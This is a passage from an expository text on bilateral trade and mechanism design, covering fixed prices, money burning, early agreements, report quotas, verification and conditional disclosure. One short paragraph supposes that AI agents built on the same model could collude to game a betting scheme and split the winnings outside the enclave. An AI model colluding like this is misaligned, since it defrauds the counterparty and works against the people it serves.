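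There may also be no loss when each side has only a few possible values, because the theorem applies only to continuous ranges of values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile deal. But if every cost from 1 to 4 and every value from 0 to 3 has some positive probability density, however small, full efficiency is again impossible.

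Liu, Qin and colleagues' worst case extends the pattern of the small example to a continuum. Nearly all buyers value the good at close to 0 and nearly all sellers have costs close to 1, but there is a tiny chance that a buyer's value is exactly 1 or a seller's cost is exactly 0. Almost all the gains come from deals between one of these rare parties and an ordinary one. Only a deal between two rare parties creates more than the rule must leave the parties. In the limit, this excess is enough to cover the shortfall on half of the other deals.

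The proof that the share never falls below one half is constructive. It puts a weight on budget balance, which penalizes deals that strain the budget. It then builds a pattern of trade one buyer value at a time, starting with the lowest and adding the cheapest sellers first, until each buyer value has met its target. The procedure could fail only if some pair had to trade more than 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues show that any case where it failed would contain a shorter one where it also failed, and repeating this leads to a contradiction.

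The worst case also depends on the order in which two limits are taken. Reversing the order gives a closely related family of distributions for which the loss disappears instead of reaching one half. The loss is smaller for more ordinary distributions. Suppose the buyer's distribution has a rising hazard rate, meaning that among buyers who would pay at least a given price, the fraction who would pay hardly any more grows as the price rises. Uniform and bell-shaped distributions have this property. Liu, Qin and Wang prove that the best feasible rule then secures at least 72.5% of the efficient gains, whatever the seller's distribution.

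*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) establishes the same guarantee of one half for markets with many buyers and sellers, each of whom trades at most once. The guarantee does depend on independence. If the value and the cost may be correlated in any way, no budget-balanced rule guarantees any fixed share of the efficient gains, according to a result cited by Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*.

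### What simple rules guarantee

The best feasible rule depends on the exact distributions, so a program that handles many kinds of sale would be easier to write and check if it used one fixed rule.

One candidate is a coin toss that decides which party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That party picks the price that is best for itself. In the uniform example the expected gain from trade is 1/8, the same as with the best fixed price, whichever side wins the toss. The program does not need to know the distributions, but the parties need them to choose their offers.

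Until 2021, nobody knew whether this rule, or any other, guaranteed a fixed share of the efficient gains for all independent distributions. That year, *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* proved a guarantee of 1/8.23, or 12%. Fei (2022), in *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade*, raised it to 32%, and Jo (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, raised it slightly further, to 1/π. *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026) then reached 1/*e*, or 37%.

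The true figure cannot be much higher. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) constructs distributions for which the coin toss secures less than 43.7%. The seller distributions contain nested, scaled-down copies of themselves, and each layer adds to the loss. So the coin toss can fall below the one half that the best feasible rule always secures, but not far below it.

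#### Fixed prices

A fixed price has stronger incentive properties, since honesty is best whatever the other side does. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that it also secures at least half of the efficient gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value and the price lies between them.

Call the fixed price *p*. A pair's gain is at most the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds *p* (if it does) plus the amount by which *p* exceeds the seller's cost (if it does). The fixed price captures the first amount whenever the seller accepts *p*, and the second whenever the buyer accepts. Since *p* is at least the seller's median and at most the buyer's, each accepts at least half the time. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, so the fixed price captures at least half of each amount on average.

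Without the condition on the medians, a fixed price can lose almost all the gains from trade. Two parties can trade at a price only if it lies between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Suppose ten kinds of pair each contribute a tenth of the gains, the first with costs and values between 0 and 0.1, the second between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Any single price then works for only one kind and captures about a tenth of the gains. With a hundred kinds, it captures about a hundredth. Choosing the price at random does not help, because the expected gain is an average of what the individual prices capture.

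The loss is proportionally smaller if we count the value of the good to whoever ends up with it, as Blumrosen and Dobzinski do. Babaioff and colleagues report that the best fixed price always secures about 73.8% of the efficient total on this measure, up from the 63% that Blumrosen and Dobzinski proved. The best feasible rule secures about 88.8%. Neither guarantee can be improved.

| Rule | Share of efficient gains, uniform example | Guaranteed share, any independent distributions |
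|---|---|---|
| Best feasible rule | 84% | 50% |
| Coin toss for who makes the offer | 75% | Between 37% and 43.7% |
| Fixed price between the medians (seller's median lower) | 75% | 50% |
| Best fixed price, no condition on the medians | 75% | None |

#### Destroying money

Babaioff and colleagues found a trading rule that beats fixed prices while keeping honesty each side's best choice, whatever the other side reports. The rule must involve chance, and the mediator must sometimes destroy money by charging the buyer more than it pays the seller.

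Suppose the seller's cost is 0 or 0.55 and the buyer's value is 0.45 or 1, with each equally likely. A seller with cost 0 and a buyer with value 0.45 can trade only at a price of at most 0.45, while a seller with cost 0.55 and a buyer with value 1 need a price of at least 0.55, so no fixed price lets both pairs trade. The program can let each of these pairs trade with probability 0.9 and let a seller with cost 0 and a buyer with value 1 trade for certain. Some payments then make honesty best for both parties. When the cost is 0 and the value is 1, the buyer pays 0.505 and the seller receives 0.495, so the program destroys 0.01. It destroys nothing when the other two pairs trade. The parties end up with 95% of the efficient gains, compared with 76% under the best fixed price.

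For some distributions, rules that destroy money have an arbitrarily large advantage over fixed prices, but even these rules do not guarantee any fixed share of the efficient gains for all distributions. Destroying money does not improve rules that need honesty to be best only on average, because such a rule can instead return the money to the parties without affecting their reports.

#### A mediator that knows nothing about the market

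Every guarantee so far requires someone to know the distributions of values, or at least their medians. Dütting and colleagues prove that if values can be any positive number, a rule designed without any information about them cannot guarantee any fixed share of the efficient total, even when that total includes the good's value to a seller who keeps it.

The cost of one other seller, drawn from the same distribution, is enough to change this. If the program uses that cost as the fixed price, it secures on average at least half of the efficient total, though it does not guarantee half of the gains. No rule without lotteries that relies on a single such cost guarantees a larger share of the total. A mediator that has handled earlier sales of the same kind could take the cost from its records, but only if the earlier seller reported it honestly.

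## Premises of the theorem that an agreement can escape

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out efficient trade only when all its conditions hold. Parties can sometimes avoid a condition, for example by signing earlier or by putting many deals into one agreement. Other conditions depend on facts that nobody chooses, such as which private values are possible.

### Signing before the parties know their values

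The theorem assumes that each party already knows its private value when it decides whether to take part. Suppose instead that two companies agree in January on how to handle a machine that one may want to buy from the other in June. In January neither knows what the machine will be worth to it.

*Incentives and Incomplete Information*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, gives a rule for such cases. Each party pays or receives the average effect of its report on the other side, so economists call it the expected-externality rule. In the uniform example, a buyer who reports *r* gets the good from every seller with a cost below *r*, which costs sellers *r*²/2 on average. The rule charges the buyer that amount, so a buyer with value *v* expects *rv* − *r*²/2, minus a constant, and does best by reporting *r* = *v*. The seller does best by reporting honestly for the same reason.

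If the constant splits the gains equally, the buyer pays the seller

1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2

whether or not they trade. Money passes only between the two of them, so the budget balances. A buyer with a value of 0.8 and a seller with a cost of 0.3 trade at 0.525. If the value is 0.4 and the cost is 0.6, they don't trade, but the buyer still pays 0.15. If the value is 0.1 and the cost is 0.9, the seller pays the buyer 0.15.

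In January, each side expects to gain 1/12 (0.083), compared with 0.070 under the midpoint rule. In June, a buyer with value *v* expects to gain *v*²/2 − 1/12, so buyers with values below 0.41 expect to lose, as do sellers with costs above 0.59. The rule gets around the theorem because each party supplies half of the 1/6 subsidy while it still expects to earn it back.

An enclave can hold deposits that keep the parties from withdrawing. If a party can withdraw only before it hears the outcome, a forfeit of 1/12 is enough, because even a buyer with a value of 0 expects to lose no more than that. If a party could refuse an outcome it has already heard, the program would need to hold the good itself, 0.75 of the buyer's money and 0.25 of the seller's, because a seller with a cost near 1 may have to sell for little more than 0.25. This uses the enclave's power to commit the parties but not its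 secrecy, so a bank that everybody trusted could do the same and publish both reports afterwards.

The rule is fragile because it makes honesty best only on average, and the average depends on the distribution. Suppose the program is designed for costs between 0 and 1, but they actually lie between 0 and 0.5. A buyer with a value of 0.2 then gets the good twice as often as the program was designed for and does best by reporting 0.4. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assume that the parties' values are independent and that everyone knows everyone's beliefs. They call this very restrictive, and they prove that a weaker condition is enough when the number of possible values is finite. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, extends their rule to public goods when a common shock affects everyone's tastes. He finds that efficiency and a balanced budget conflict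 with even a weak robustness requirement.

Parties also often know their values before they can sign an agreement. Someone who has lived in a house for years knows what price would persuade them to leave. If a company that already knows its value proposes an early agreement, the other side should wonder why, since a buyer would gladly sign with a value of 0.9 but not with a value of 0.2. Early signing suits goods that a party can value only by inspecting them, such as a data set. A program could take the buyer's deposit before it shows the data to the buyer's agent. But the seller would also have to be unsure of its cost when it signs.

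### The right to quit

A party that signs early may still be able to leave later. Compte and Jehiel (2007), in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, point out that most labour contracts allow employees to leave, while employers generally face limits on replacing them. Under the expected-externality rule, a buyer who must pay 0.15 and gets nothing would quit immediately if allowed to.

If parties can quit at the end, other ways to escape the theorem also fail. Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, study parties who divide a sum of known size. Each privately knows its outside option, which is what it would get by walking away. Each can veto the result, so it always gets at least its outside option, and no outsider adds money. They show that some inefficiency is inevitable however the outside options are correlated, as long as the private information is dispersed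 among the parties.

*Conflict with Quitting Rights* reaches a similar result for disputes in which only one side has private information and the payoff from litigation depends on what the other side believes. If either side can quit at any stage, no budget-balanced settlement can guarantee both sides what they would get from litigation. This may explain why people pay for lawsuits and arbitration when they could settle for free.

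An enclave can remove the right to quit when it holds everything at stake, such as a payment and a digital file, but it cannot hold an employee's future work.

### Values with gaps between them

Efficient trade is also sometimes possible when each side has only a few possible values, a case the theorem does not cover. Suppose the buyer's value is 1 or *y* and the seller's cost is 0 or 1 − *y*, where *y* is below 1/2. The value and cost are independent, and each one's two possibilities are equally likely. Trade is then efficient for three of the four possible pairs.

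| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain | Price if *y* = 0.3 | Price if *y* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *y* | 0 | *y* | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 − *y* | *y* | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| *y* | 1 − *y* | Negative | No deal | No deal |

When *y* = 0.3, a buyer with a value of 1 who reports honestly gains 0.5 from a seller with a cost of 0 and 0.3 from a seller with a cost of 0.7, for an average of 0.4. If it claims 0.3 instead, it buys only from the zero-cost seller and gains 0.7 half the time, for an average of 0.35, so it reports honestly. A buyer with a value of 0.3 breaks even by reporting honestly and would lose money by claiming 1. The seller's incentives mirror the buyer's, so every worthwhile deal happens at these prices.

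With *y* = 0.2, the honest buyer averages 0.35 and the liar 0.4. Other prices don't help. A buyer with a value of 1 can always pose as one with a value of *y* and get the good half the time, so it must expect at least (1 − *y*)/2. A zero-cost seller must expect the same. Each of these types appears half the time, so the two sides together must expect at least (1 − *y*)/2 per pair. The three deals create (1 + 2*y*)/4. Efficient trade is therefore possible exactly when

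(1 + 2*y*)/4 ≥ (1 − *y*)/2, or *y* ≥ 1/4.

At *y* = 0.2, the deals create an expected gain of 0.35, but the parties must together expect 0.4. Without a subsidy, the best rule refuses each of the two smaller deals with probability 1/6 and keeps 95% of the gains. The loss is largest, at about 7%, when *y* is about 0.13.

Gaps between possible values help because they prevent a buyer from understating its value slightly, as it would gain by doing if values were continuous. Here, a buyer with a value of 1 can understate only by claiming 0.3, which loses it a deal worth 0.3 whenever the seller's cost is high.

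The program can't create gaps between the parties' values by restricting what they report. If it accepted only reports of 1 and 0.3, a buyer with a value of 0.6 would choose whichever suited it better. The gaps need not be completely empty, though. At *y* = 0.3, the buyer loses 0.05 by lying, so a small fraction of parties with in-between values would not give the others a reason to lie. The program would lose at most some of the few deals involving those in-between parties, and so would fall slightly short of efficiency, as the theorem requires.

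### Side bets on correlated values

If the buyer's and seller's private values are correlated, each party's value gives it information about the other's, and the program can use that information to test reports. Crémer and McLean (1988) developed this idea for auctions in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*.

In the example with *y* = 0.2, efficient trade fails by a small margin. Now suppose that high values tend to go with high costs. A buyer with a value of 1 faces a cost of 0.8 with probability 55%, and a buyer with a value of 0.2 faces a cost of 0 with the same probability. Under the prices in the table, a buyer with a value of 1 now gains only 0.025 by claiming 0.2. The program can cancel this gain by attaching a bet to every report of 0.2. The buyer wins about 0.11 if the seller reports a cost of 0 and loses about 0.14 if the seller reports 0.8.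 The bet is fair for a buyer whose value really is 0.2, but a buyer with a value of 1 expects to lose 0.025 on it, because that buyer is more likely to face a cost of 0.8. A similar bet keeps the seller honest.

The weaker the correlation, the larger the bet has to be.

| Chance that a high value meets a high cost | Gain from lying without a bet | Buyer wins | Buyer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
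| 51% | 0.045 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 50.1% | 0.0495 | 12.35 | 12.40 |

In the last row, a buyer must be willing to lose $12.4 million over a good worth $200,000 to it. Few people would sign such an agreement, and someone who had just lost the bet would quit if the law allowed it. The odds must also be exact. If the true chance is 50% instead of 50.1%, a low-value buyer expects to lose about 0.025 on the bet and gains nothing from the trade, so it stays out.

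Someone also has to take the other side of the bet. If the seller took it, the seller's own report would decide who won. An outsider would break even on average. Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, study payments that balance exactly among the parties themselves. They find that voluntary, budget-balanced rules can carry out every decision rule with a non-negative expected surplus if and only if the distribution satisfies both Crémer and McLean's condition and a further one they call identifiability. They also show that nearly all distributions satisfy identifiability when there are at least three parties, which leaves out a sale between two.

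AI agents might make such bets more practical. If the buyer's and the seller's agents are built on the same model, they may estimate the value of a patent or a company in similar ways, which may correlate their principals' private values more closely than if two people had judged separately. This is speculative, and someone would have to measure the correlation. Similar agents may also find it easier to collude against the bookmaker. With the bets in the last row, a pair that always reports a value of 0.2 and a cost of 0 wins 12.35 every time and could split the winnings outside the enclave.

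### Shared ownership

The theorem assumes that one party owns the whole good at the start. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) showed that efficient trade can become possible when the parties begin as co-owners.

Suppose two partners own a good in shares *s* and 1 − *s*, and what the whole good is worth to each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Efficiency means that the partner with the higher value ends up with all of it. In the uniform case, payoff equivalence gives the condition

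*s*² + (1 − *s*)² ≤ 2/3,

which holds when each partner owns between 21% and 79%. With a sole owner, the left side is 1, and the shortfall works out at the familiar subsidy of 1/6.

With equal shares, a simple auction is enough to give the whole good to the partner who values it more. Each partner submits a sealed bid for the whole good, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at half the average of the two bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/6. Partners with values above 1/2 bid less than their value because they will probably buy, and those with values below 1/2 bid more because they will probably sell. Only a partner with a value of exactly 1/2 bids honestly, but both use the same increasing formula, so the higher value always wins. Partners with values of 0.6 and 0.4 bid 0.567 and 0.433, and the first buys the second's half for 0.25. The same pair failed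 to trade under the midpoint rule when the seller, with a cost of 0.4, owned the whole good. A partner with a value of 1/2 gains least from taking part, but still expects to gain 1/24.

A sole owner cannot use this result by first selling the buyer a stake, because that sale is part of the bargaining and the theorem covers the whole procedure. The parties would have to share ownership from the start, before they know who will value the good more, so this way around the theorem often depends on timing too. It suits joint ventures and inherited property better than ordinary sales. A partner also needs enough cash to buy the other out.

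An enclave can run the auction and, if the asset is digital, hold it for both partners in the meantime. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study when two agents can trade two assets efficiently, with voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

### Many deals in one agreement

#### Quotas on reports

Parties that make many similar deals can limit one another's lies. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proposed that each party submit reports for all the deals together and that each possible report appear as often as everyone expects. As the number of independent deals grows, the outcome approaches efficiency.

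In 100 sales of separate goods with *y* = 0.2 and the prices in the table, the buyer must report a value of 1 in exactly 50 sales and 0.2 in the other 50. A buyer that falsely reports 0.2 in one sale gains 0.05 on average, but must then report 1 in a sale where its value is 0.2, and loses 0.45 there. The quota therefore leads the buyer to report 0.2 where that is its true value.

Quotas themselves cause some false reports, because a buyer rarely has exactly 50 high values in 100 sales. A buyer with 54 has to misreport four of them. On average, each side misreports about 4 times over 100 sales and about 40 times over 10,000. With this simple version of the rule, these errors reduce the gains by about 4.5% over 100 sales, hardly better than the 5% loss under the best rule for a single sale. Over 10,000 sales, they reduce the gains by about 0.5%.

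A buyer would do better to stay out of the agreement only if 28 or fewer of its 100 values were high, which happens less than once in 100,000 agreements. But the buyer must not be able to refuse individual sales, because it would refuse any sale where it has to report a value of 1 for a good worth 0.2 to it.

Secrecy helps if the sales happen one after another, because a seller who could see the buyer's reports would know towards the end which ones the buyer still had to make, and could adjust its own reports. An enclave can hide the tally of reports, though the seller can still infer part of it from prices and failed deals. The method also requires values to vary from sale to sale. If a buyer has a high value in all 100 sales, the quota forces it to make 50 false reports.

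#### Repeated trade through an intermediary

The same two parties can also trade round after round, with either free to leave at the start of any round. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (Lamba, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which such trade can be efficient. Lamba's worked example is the two-value case above, and he finds the same threshold for a single round.

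In his simplest rule, an intermediary collects a fee from each party every round and then sets prices that make honesty best whatever the other side reports. The buyer pays the lowest value it could have reported and still got the good, and the seller receives the highest cost it could have reported and still sold. With *y* = 0.2 and fresh values each round, when a buyer with a value of 1 meets a seller with zero cost, the buyer pays 0.2 and the seller receives 0.8, so the intermediary loses 0.6. It earns 0.2 on each of the two smaller deals. It loses 0.05 per round on average, which a fee of 0.025 from each side covers.

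A buyer with a value of 0.2 gains nothing in the current round but pays the fee anyway, because it expects to gain 0.175 in the next round after paying that round's fee. It stays as long as it values a gain in the next round at least an eighth as much as the same gain now. Each round is therefore like an agreement signed early, because the fee buys access to trades whose values nobody knows yet. The threat of losing that access works only if a party that leaves cannot return under another name.

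Persistent values weaken the scheme, because a buyer with a low value today expects a low value tomorrow. Lamba proves that however persistent values are, parties can trade efficiently if they are patient enough. He also proves that if efficient trade is impossible in a single round, then for any fixed level of patience it remains impossible when values are persistent enough. In his numerical example, replacing the fee each round with a single payment at the start would require a payment 14 to 20 times the largest fee.

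The parties can sometimes insure each other without the intermediary, with the seller at times paying the buyer after a round with no trade. Lamba finds that without an intermediary's money, if the parties see their own payments, showing them each other's reports at the end of each round is better for efficiency than hiding them. An enclave that never reveals the reports could therefore block efficient trade that open records would allow, unless it had its own funds. But if the parties can spy on each other's current values, the intermediary helps because it can make honest reporting the best choice even for a party that knows the other's value. Direct payments between the parties cannot always do this.

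#### Groups that share one deal

There may be one deal between two groups instead of many deals between two parties. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (Xu, Zhang and Conitzer, 2023) uses the example of an amateur soccer club that wants the right to use another club's field. Each member has a private value or cost. Every member of the buying club pays the same increase in fees, and every member of the selling club gets the same reduction.

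They prove that if buyers value the good more than sellers on average, a simple rule approaches full efficiency as the groups grow. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and costs between 0 and 0.8. With 100 members on each side, the average value is almost certain to exceed the average cost, so trading at a price of 0.5 is nearly always efficient, and the program hardly needs the members' private information. If sellers value the good at least as much on average, no rule achieves efficiency in general, but the possible gain per member shrinks to zero as the groups grow.

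In this model, participation has to be worthwhile for each group as a whole. A member who loves the field and finds it sold at 0.5 is worse off but cannot veto the deal. If every member had a veto, the deal would depend on the most reluctant member.

### Outside money

A sponsor could pay the subsidy, but this is expensive and the parties may cheat the sponsor. Under the payments used to prove the theorem, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. A buyer with a value of 0.3 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 have no reason to trade. But if they agree that the buyer will report 1 and the seller will report 0, the buyer pays nothing and the seller receives 1 from the sponsor. The trade itself loses 0.2, which leaves them 0.8 to share. The enclave keeps each report secret from the other side, but it can't stop them from agreeing beforehand on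 what to report.

A sponsor can avoid this by using the expected-externality rule and giving each party a fixed 1/12, so that the subsidy doesn't depend on the reports. However, people would receive it just for turning up, so it would attract buyers and sellers who have nothing to trade.

### Parties who dislike risk

The theorem assumes that a gain of 0.2 is twice as good as a gain of 0.1. A party that dislikes risk cares more about getting some gain than about doubling it, so it misreports its value or cost by less. Suppose the buyer's report sets the price, the seller accepts any price above its cost, and the buyer's satisfaction from a gain *x* is *x* raised to the power 1/4. Doubling the gain then raises the buyer's satisfaction by only 19%. The buyer reports four fifths of its value, instead of the half it would report if it were indifferent to risk. The expected gain from trade, measured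 in money, rises from 0.125 to 0.16, which is 96% of the gain from efficient trade.

Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, go further and show that fully efficient trade is often possible when payoffs are not linear in money. An enclave doesn't affect this, because the parties' attitudes to risk don't depend on it. The result applies best to someone selling a home or settling a large claim. It applies less well to a company that makes thousands of small deals, because the company can value each one at its expected profit. It also applies less well to an AI agent instructed to maximise its principal's expected profit, because the agent's payoffs are linear in money by design.

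### Parties who misjudge each other

The theorem concerns equilibria, but people meeting a new procedure for the first time may misjudge each other's plans. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, shows that such mistakes mostly do not make more agreements possible. He asks when a rule can guarantee its intended outcome for every expectation in a wide range, including those of players who think only a few steps ahead.

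In a broad class of such models, the honesty constraint is still necessary, so efficient trade with a balanced budget remains impossible. The class includes every model in which each party, whatever its private value, could hold some permitted expectation under which it would not want to imitate a party with a different value. Full efficiency may still be possible when parties fail to notice that they would gain from imitation, or when the designer accepts different outcomes for different expectations. In the second case, the program could give a buyer and a seller separate reasons to be honest, each based on a different belief about what the other will do, though at least one of those beliefs would be wrong.

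## What changes when the mediator can check inputs

Early signing and quotas change what a party earns by lying, whereas a mediator that can check reports against evidence rules some lies out. If a buyer with a value of 0.8 cannot pass for one with a value of 0.6, no rule has to reward it for not trying. In the earlier notation, the honesty constraint becomes

*U*(*t* | *t*) ≥ *U*(*s* | *t*) for every *t* and every *s* that a party in situation *t* can get past the check.

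Secrecy, by contrast, rules out no lies.

In the running example, checking one side is enough. Suppose the program can establish the buyer's value and sets the price equal to it. The seller's report then affects only whether the seller accepts that price, so the seller has no reason to lie, and every worthwhile deal happens. Without checks, an efficient rule must leave each side an expected gain of 1/6, which together is twice what the trades produce. With the buyer checked, the rule no longer has to leave the buyer anything, and the trades produce exactly the seller's 1/6. To share the gains, the parties could toss a coin to decide whose number the program checks and uses as the price. Each side then expects 1/12.

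### Checks that miss some lies

Most checks are imperfect, but under the midpoint rule an imperfect check can be enough to remove the incentive to lie. An honest buyer with value *v* expects *v*²/4, and the best lie earns *v*²/3. If a check catches any lie a quarter of the time and cancels the deal, the lie earns three quarters of *v*²/3, or *v*²/4, which is no more than honesty earns. The same holds for the seller. This works only if the check catches small lies as often as large ones and never fails an honest report. If it wrongly failed one honest report in ten on each side, it would cancel 19% of the good deals, a larger loss than the 16% that lying causes. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study tests that a party passes with a probability that depends on its true situation. They find that the most profitable rule changes continuously as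 the tests change.

Other checks catch only large lies. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modelled partial verification by letting a party's true situation determine which messages it can send. Suppose an appraiser rejects any reported value more than 0.1 away from the truth. If the program treats the reports that pass as true, the Myerson–Satterthwaite proof still applies, because it only compares each buyer with others whose values are almost the same.

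The program can do better by assuming that both parties lie as far as the appraiser allows. It adds 0.1 to the buyer's report and subtracts 0.1 from the seller's, so every worthwhile deal happens even though both reports are false. A buyer with a value of 0.6, for example, reports 0.5, which the program treats as 0.6. To be treated as 0.5, the buyer would have to report 0.4, which the appraiser would reject. Without the appraiser, this kind of correction would fail because the parties would shade their reports further.

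No rule that asks for true numbers does as well with this appraiser, so the revelation principle fails. Green and Laffont identified which kinds of partial verification preserve it. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive, so they also consider rules under which parties do not report truthfully. They show that partial verification can make efficient trade between a buyer and a seller possible when it otherwise would not be.

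In *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz fit evidence into Myerson's 1982 version of the revelation principle, in which the mediator also recommends actions. They show that, for rules without lotteries, controlling by contract which evidence a party presents is generally valuable. An enclave that already holds the documents can provide that control.

### Why a party might refuse to be checked

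A party with good news has a reason to prove it, which puts pressure on others to prove what they can. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, explain the standard argument, due to Grossman and Milgrom and known as unraveling. Suppose an employer pays each worker what it believes the worker can produce, and every worker can prove their productivity. The best worker will prove it, since otherwise the employer would pay them less than they can produce. Anyone who stays silent is therefore not the best, so the second-best worker also gains by offering proof, and so on down the line.

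If some people have no evidence to show, some of those who do have evidence will hide it. Suppose businesses are worth anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, half of the owners have audited accounts, and a buyer pays what it expects a business to be worth. The mediator can't tell whether an owner who shows nothing has no accounts or is hiding bad ones. In equilibrium, the buyer values such a business at about 0.41, and owners whose accounts show less than that keep them private.

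Unraveling can also fail because proving one fact reveals another. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, two countries are on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers a split. If Country 2 rejects it, they fight, and the winner takes everything. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, which Country 1 could attack whether or not there is a war. Inspectors who assess the army would also learn where the weak point is.

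The formulas in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) allow any numbers that meet certain conditions. Suppose Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that Country 2 is strong. Hitting the weak point raises Country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers Country 2's by 0.15, while attacking the wrong place lowers Country 1's by 0.2.

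Country 1 can offer 0.5, which either type would accept, or 0.2, which only a weak Country 2 would accept. The low offer gives Country 1 an average of 0.675, because it keeps 0.8 three times out of four and otherwise gets 0.3 from war. The high offer gives it 0.5, so it offers 0.2 and goes to war if Country 2 is strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that Country 1 takes this risk whenever the probability of a strong army is below a threshold, which is 0.6 with these numbers.

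A strong Country 2 could let the inspectors in and receive an offer of 0.5, as much as it expects from fighting. But Country 1 would then attack the weak point, leaving Country 2 with 0.35. So Country 2 refuses the inspection, and the two countries fight a war in which they lose a combined 0.2.

### Disclosure on condition

In this example, Country 2 would accept the inspection if Country 1 first bound itself not to exploit what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton generalize this idea in a theorem about parties that can make binding commitments and prove their private information to each other.

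1. Each party submits a program that decides what the party will do and to whom it will disclose its information. Both decisions can depend on the programs the other parties submit.
2. If everyone submits the agreed program, each party's program proves its information to the others, and all of them carry out the agreed plan.
3. If one party submits something else, the others disclose nothing to it and act so as to hold its payoff down.

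The punishing parties must keep their information from the deviator, because the participation constraint measures how well a party could do without knowing it.

By the theorem, these programs can sustain exactly the feasible payoffs that meet the participation constraint, including efficient ones. Forges found that commitments without disclosure must also meet the honesty constraint. In the war example, such commitments cannot give 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one, because the weak one would claim to be strong. With disclosure, the weak one cannot prove a strength it does not have. In a sale, a buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 got no deal under the midpoint rule, but with disclosure they can prove both numbers and trade at 0.5.

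DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution to the war example gives Country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning. A strong Country 2 gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and Country 1 gets 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it expects from fighting a strong opponent. However, a weak Country 2 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2, so with these numbers Country 1's average falls from 0.675 to 0.625. The theorem allows this because Country 1 would average only 0.525 if it fought Country 2 regardless of type. The theorem also allows a split that gives a strong Country 2 0.55 and a weak one 0.2, which leaves nobody worse off than before.

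This range of outcomes is also a weakness, because the theorem does not determine which one the parties will choose. In the sale, it allows a price of 0.5, a price of 0.59, or no trade.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are also fragile, since two developers are unlikely to write identical code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct programs that simulate each other and cooperate if the other does. To avoid simulating each other forever, each program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. A cheater can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton judged that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment ability that their theorem assumes.

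Parties can also release verified information in stages. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) studies a buyer and a seller who exchange verifiable signals about their values. The best procedure for them either leads to efficient trade after finitely many rounds or never ends.

### Checking strength without showing the weak point

A confidential mediator makes the war example much easier to solve. The inspectors' data goes into an enclave, and the program releases one word, "strong" or "weak". Country 1 learns nothing about the weak point and would lose 0.05 on average by attacking a place chosen at random, so it doesn't attack, and no promise about the weak point is necessary. DiGiovanni and Clifton reach the same conclusion about a country that can prove its strength separately.

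| If Country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Open inspection, then an attack on the weak point | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Conditional disclosure, on DiGiovanni and Clifton's terms | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mediator announces strength only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, Country 1 still makes the only offer, so it keeps everything saved by avoiding war, and Country 2 gains nothing by taking part. If Country 1 can make a binding promise, the program could announce the result only after Country 1 has promised to give Country 2, say, 0.55 if Country 2 is strong.

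Secrecy helps more here than in a single sale with uncheckable reports, where it left the gains unchanged. It makes Country 2 willing to be checked, and it replaces a promise not to attack, which usually nobody in peace talks can enforce. Secrecy would achieve little without the check, because a weak country would also report that it was strong.

The check depends on what the inspectors see. If Country 2 has borrowed the tanks on the parade ground, the program will still announce "strong".

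### Facts that come to light later

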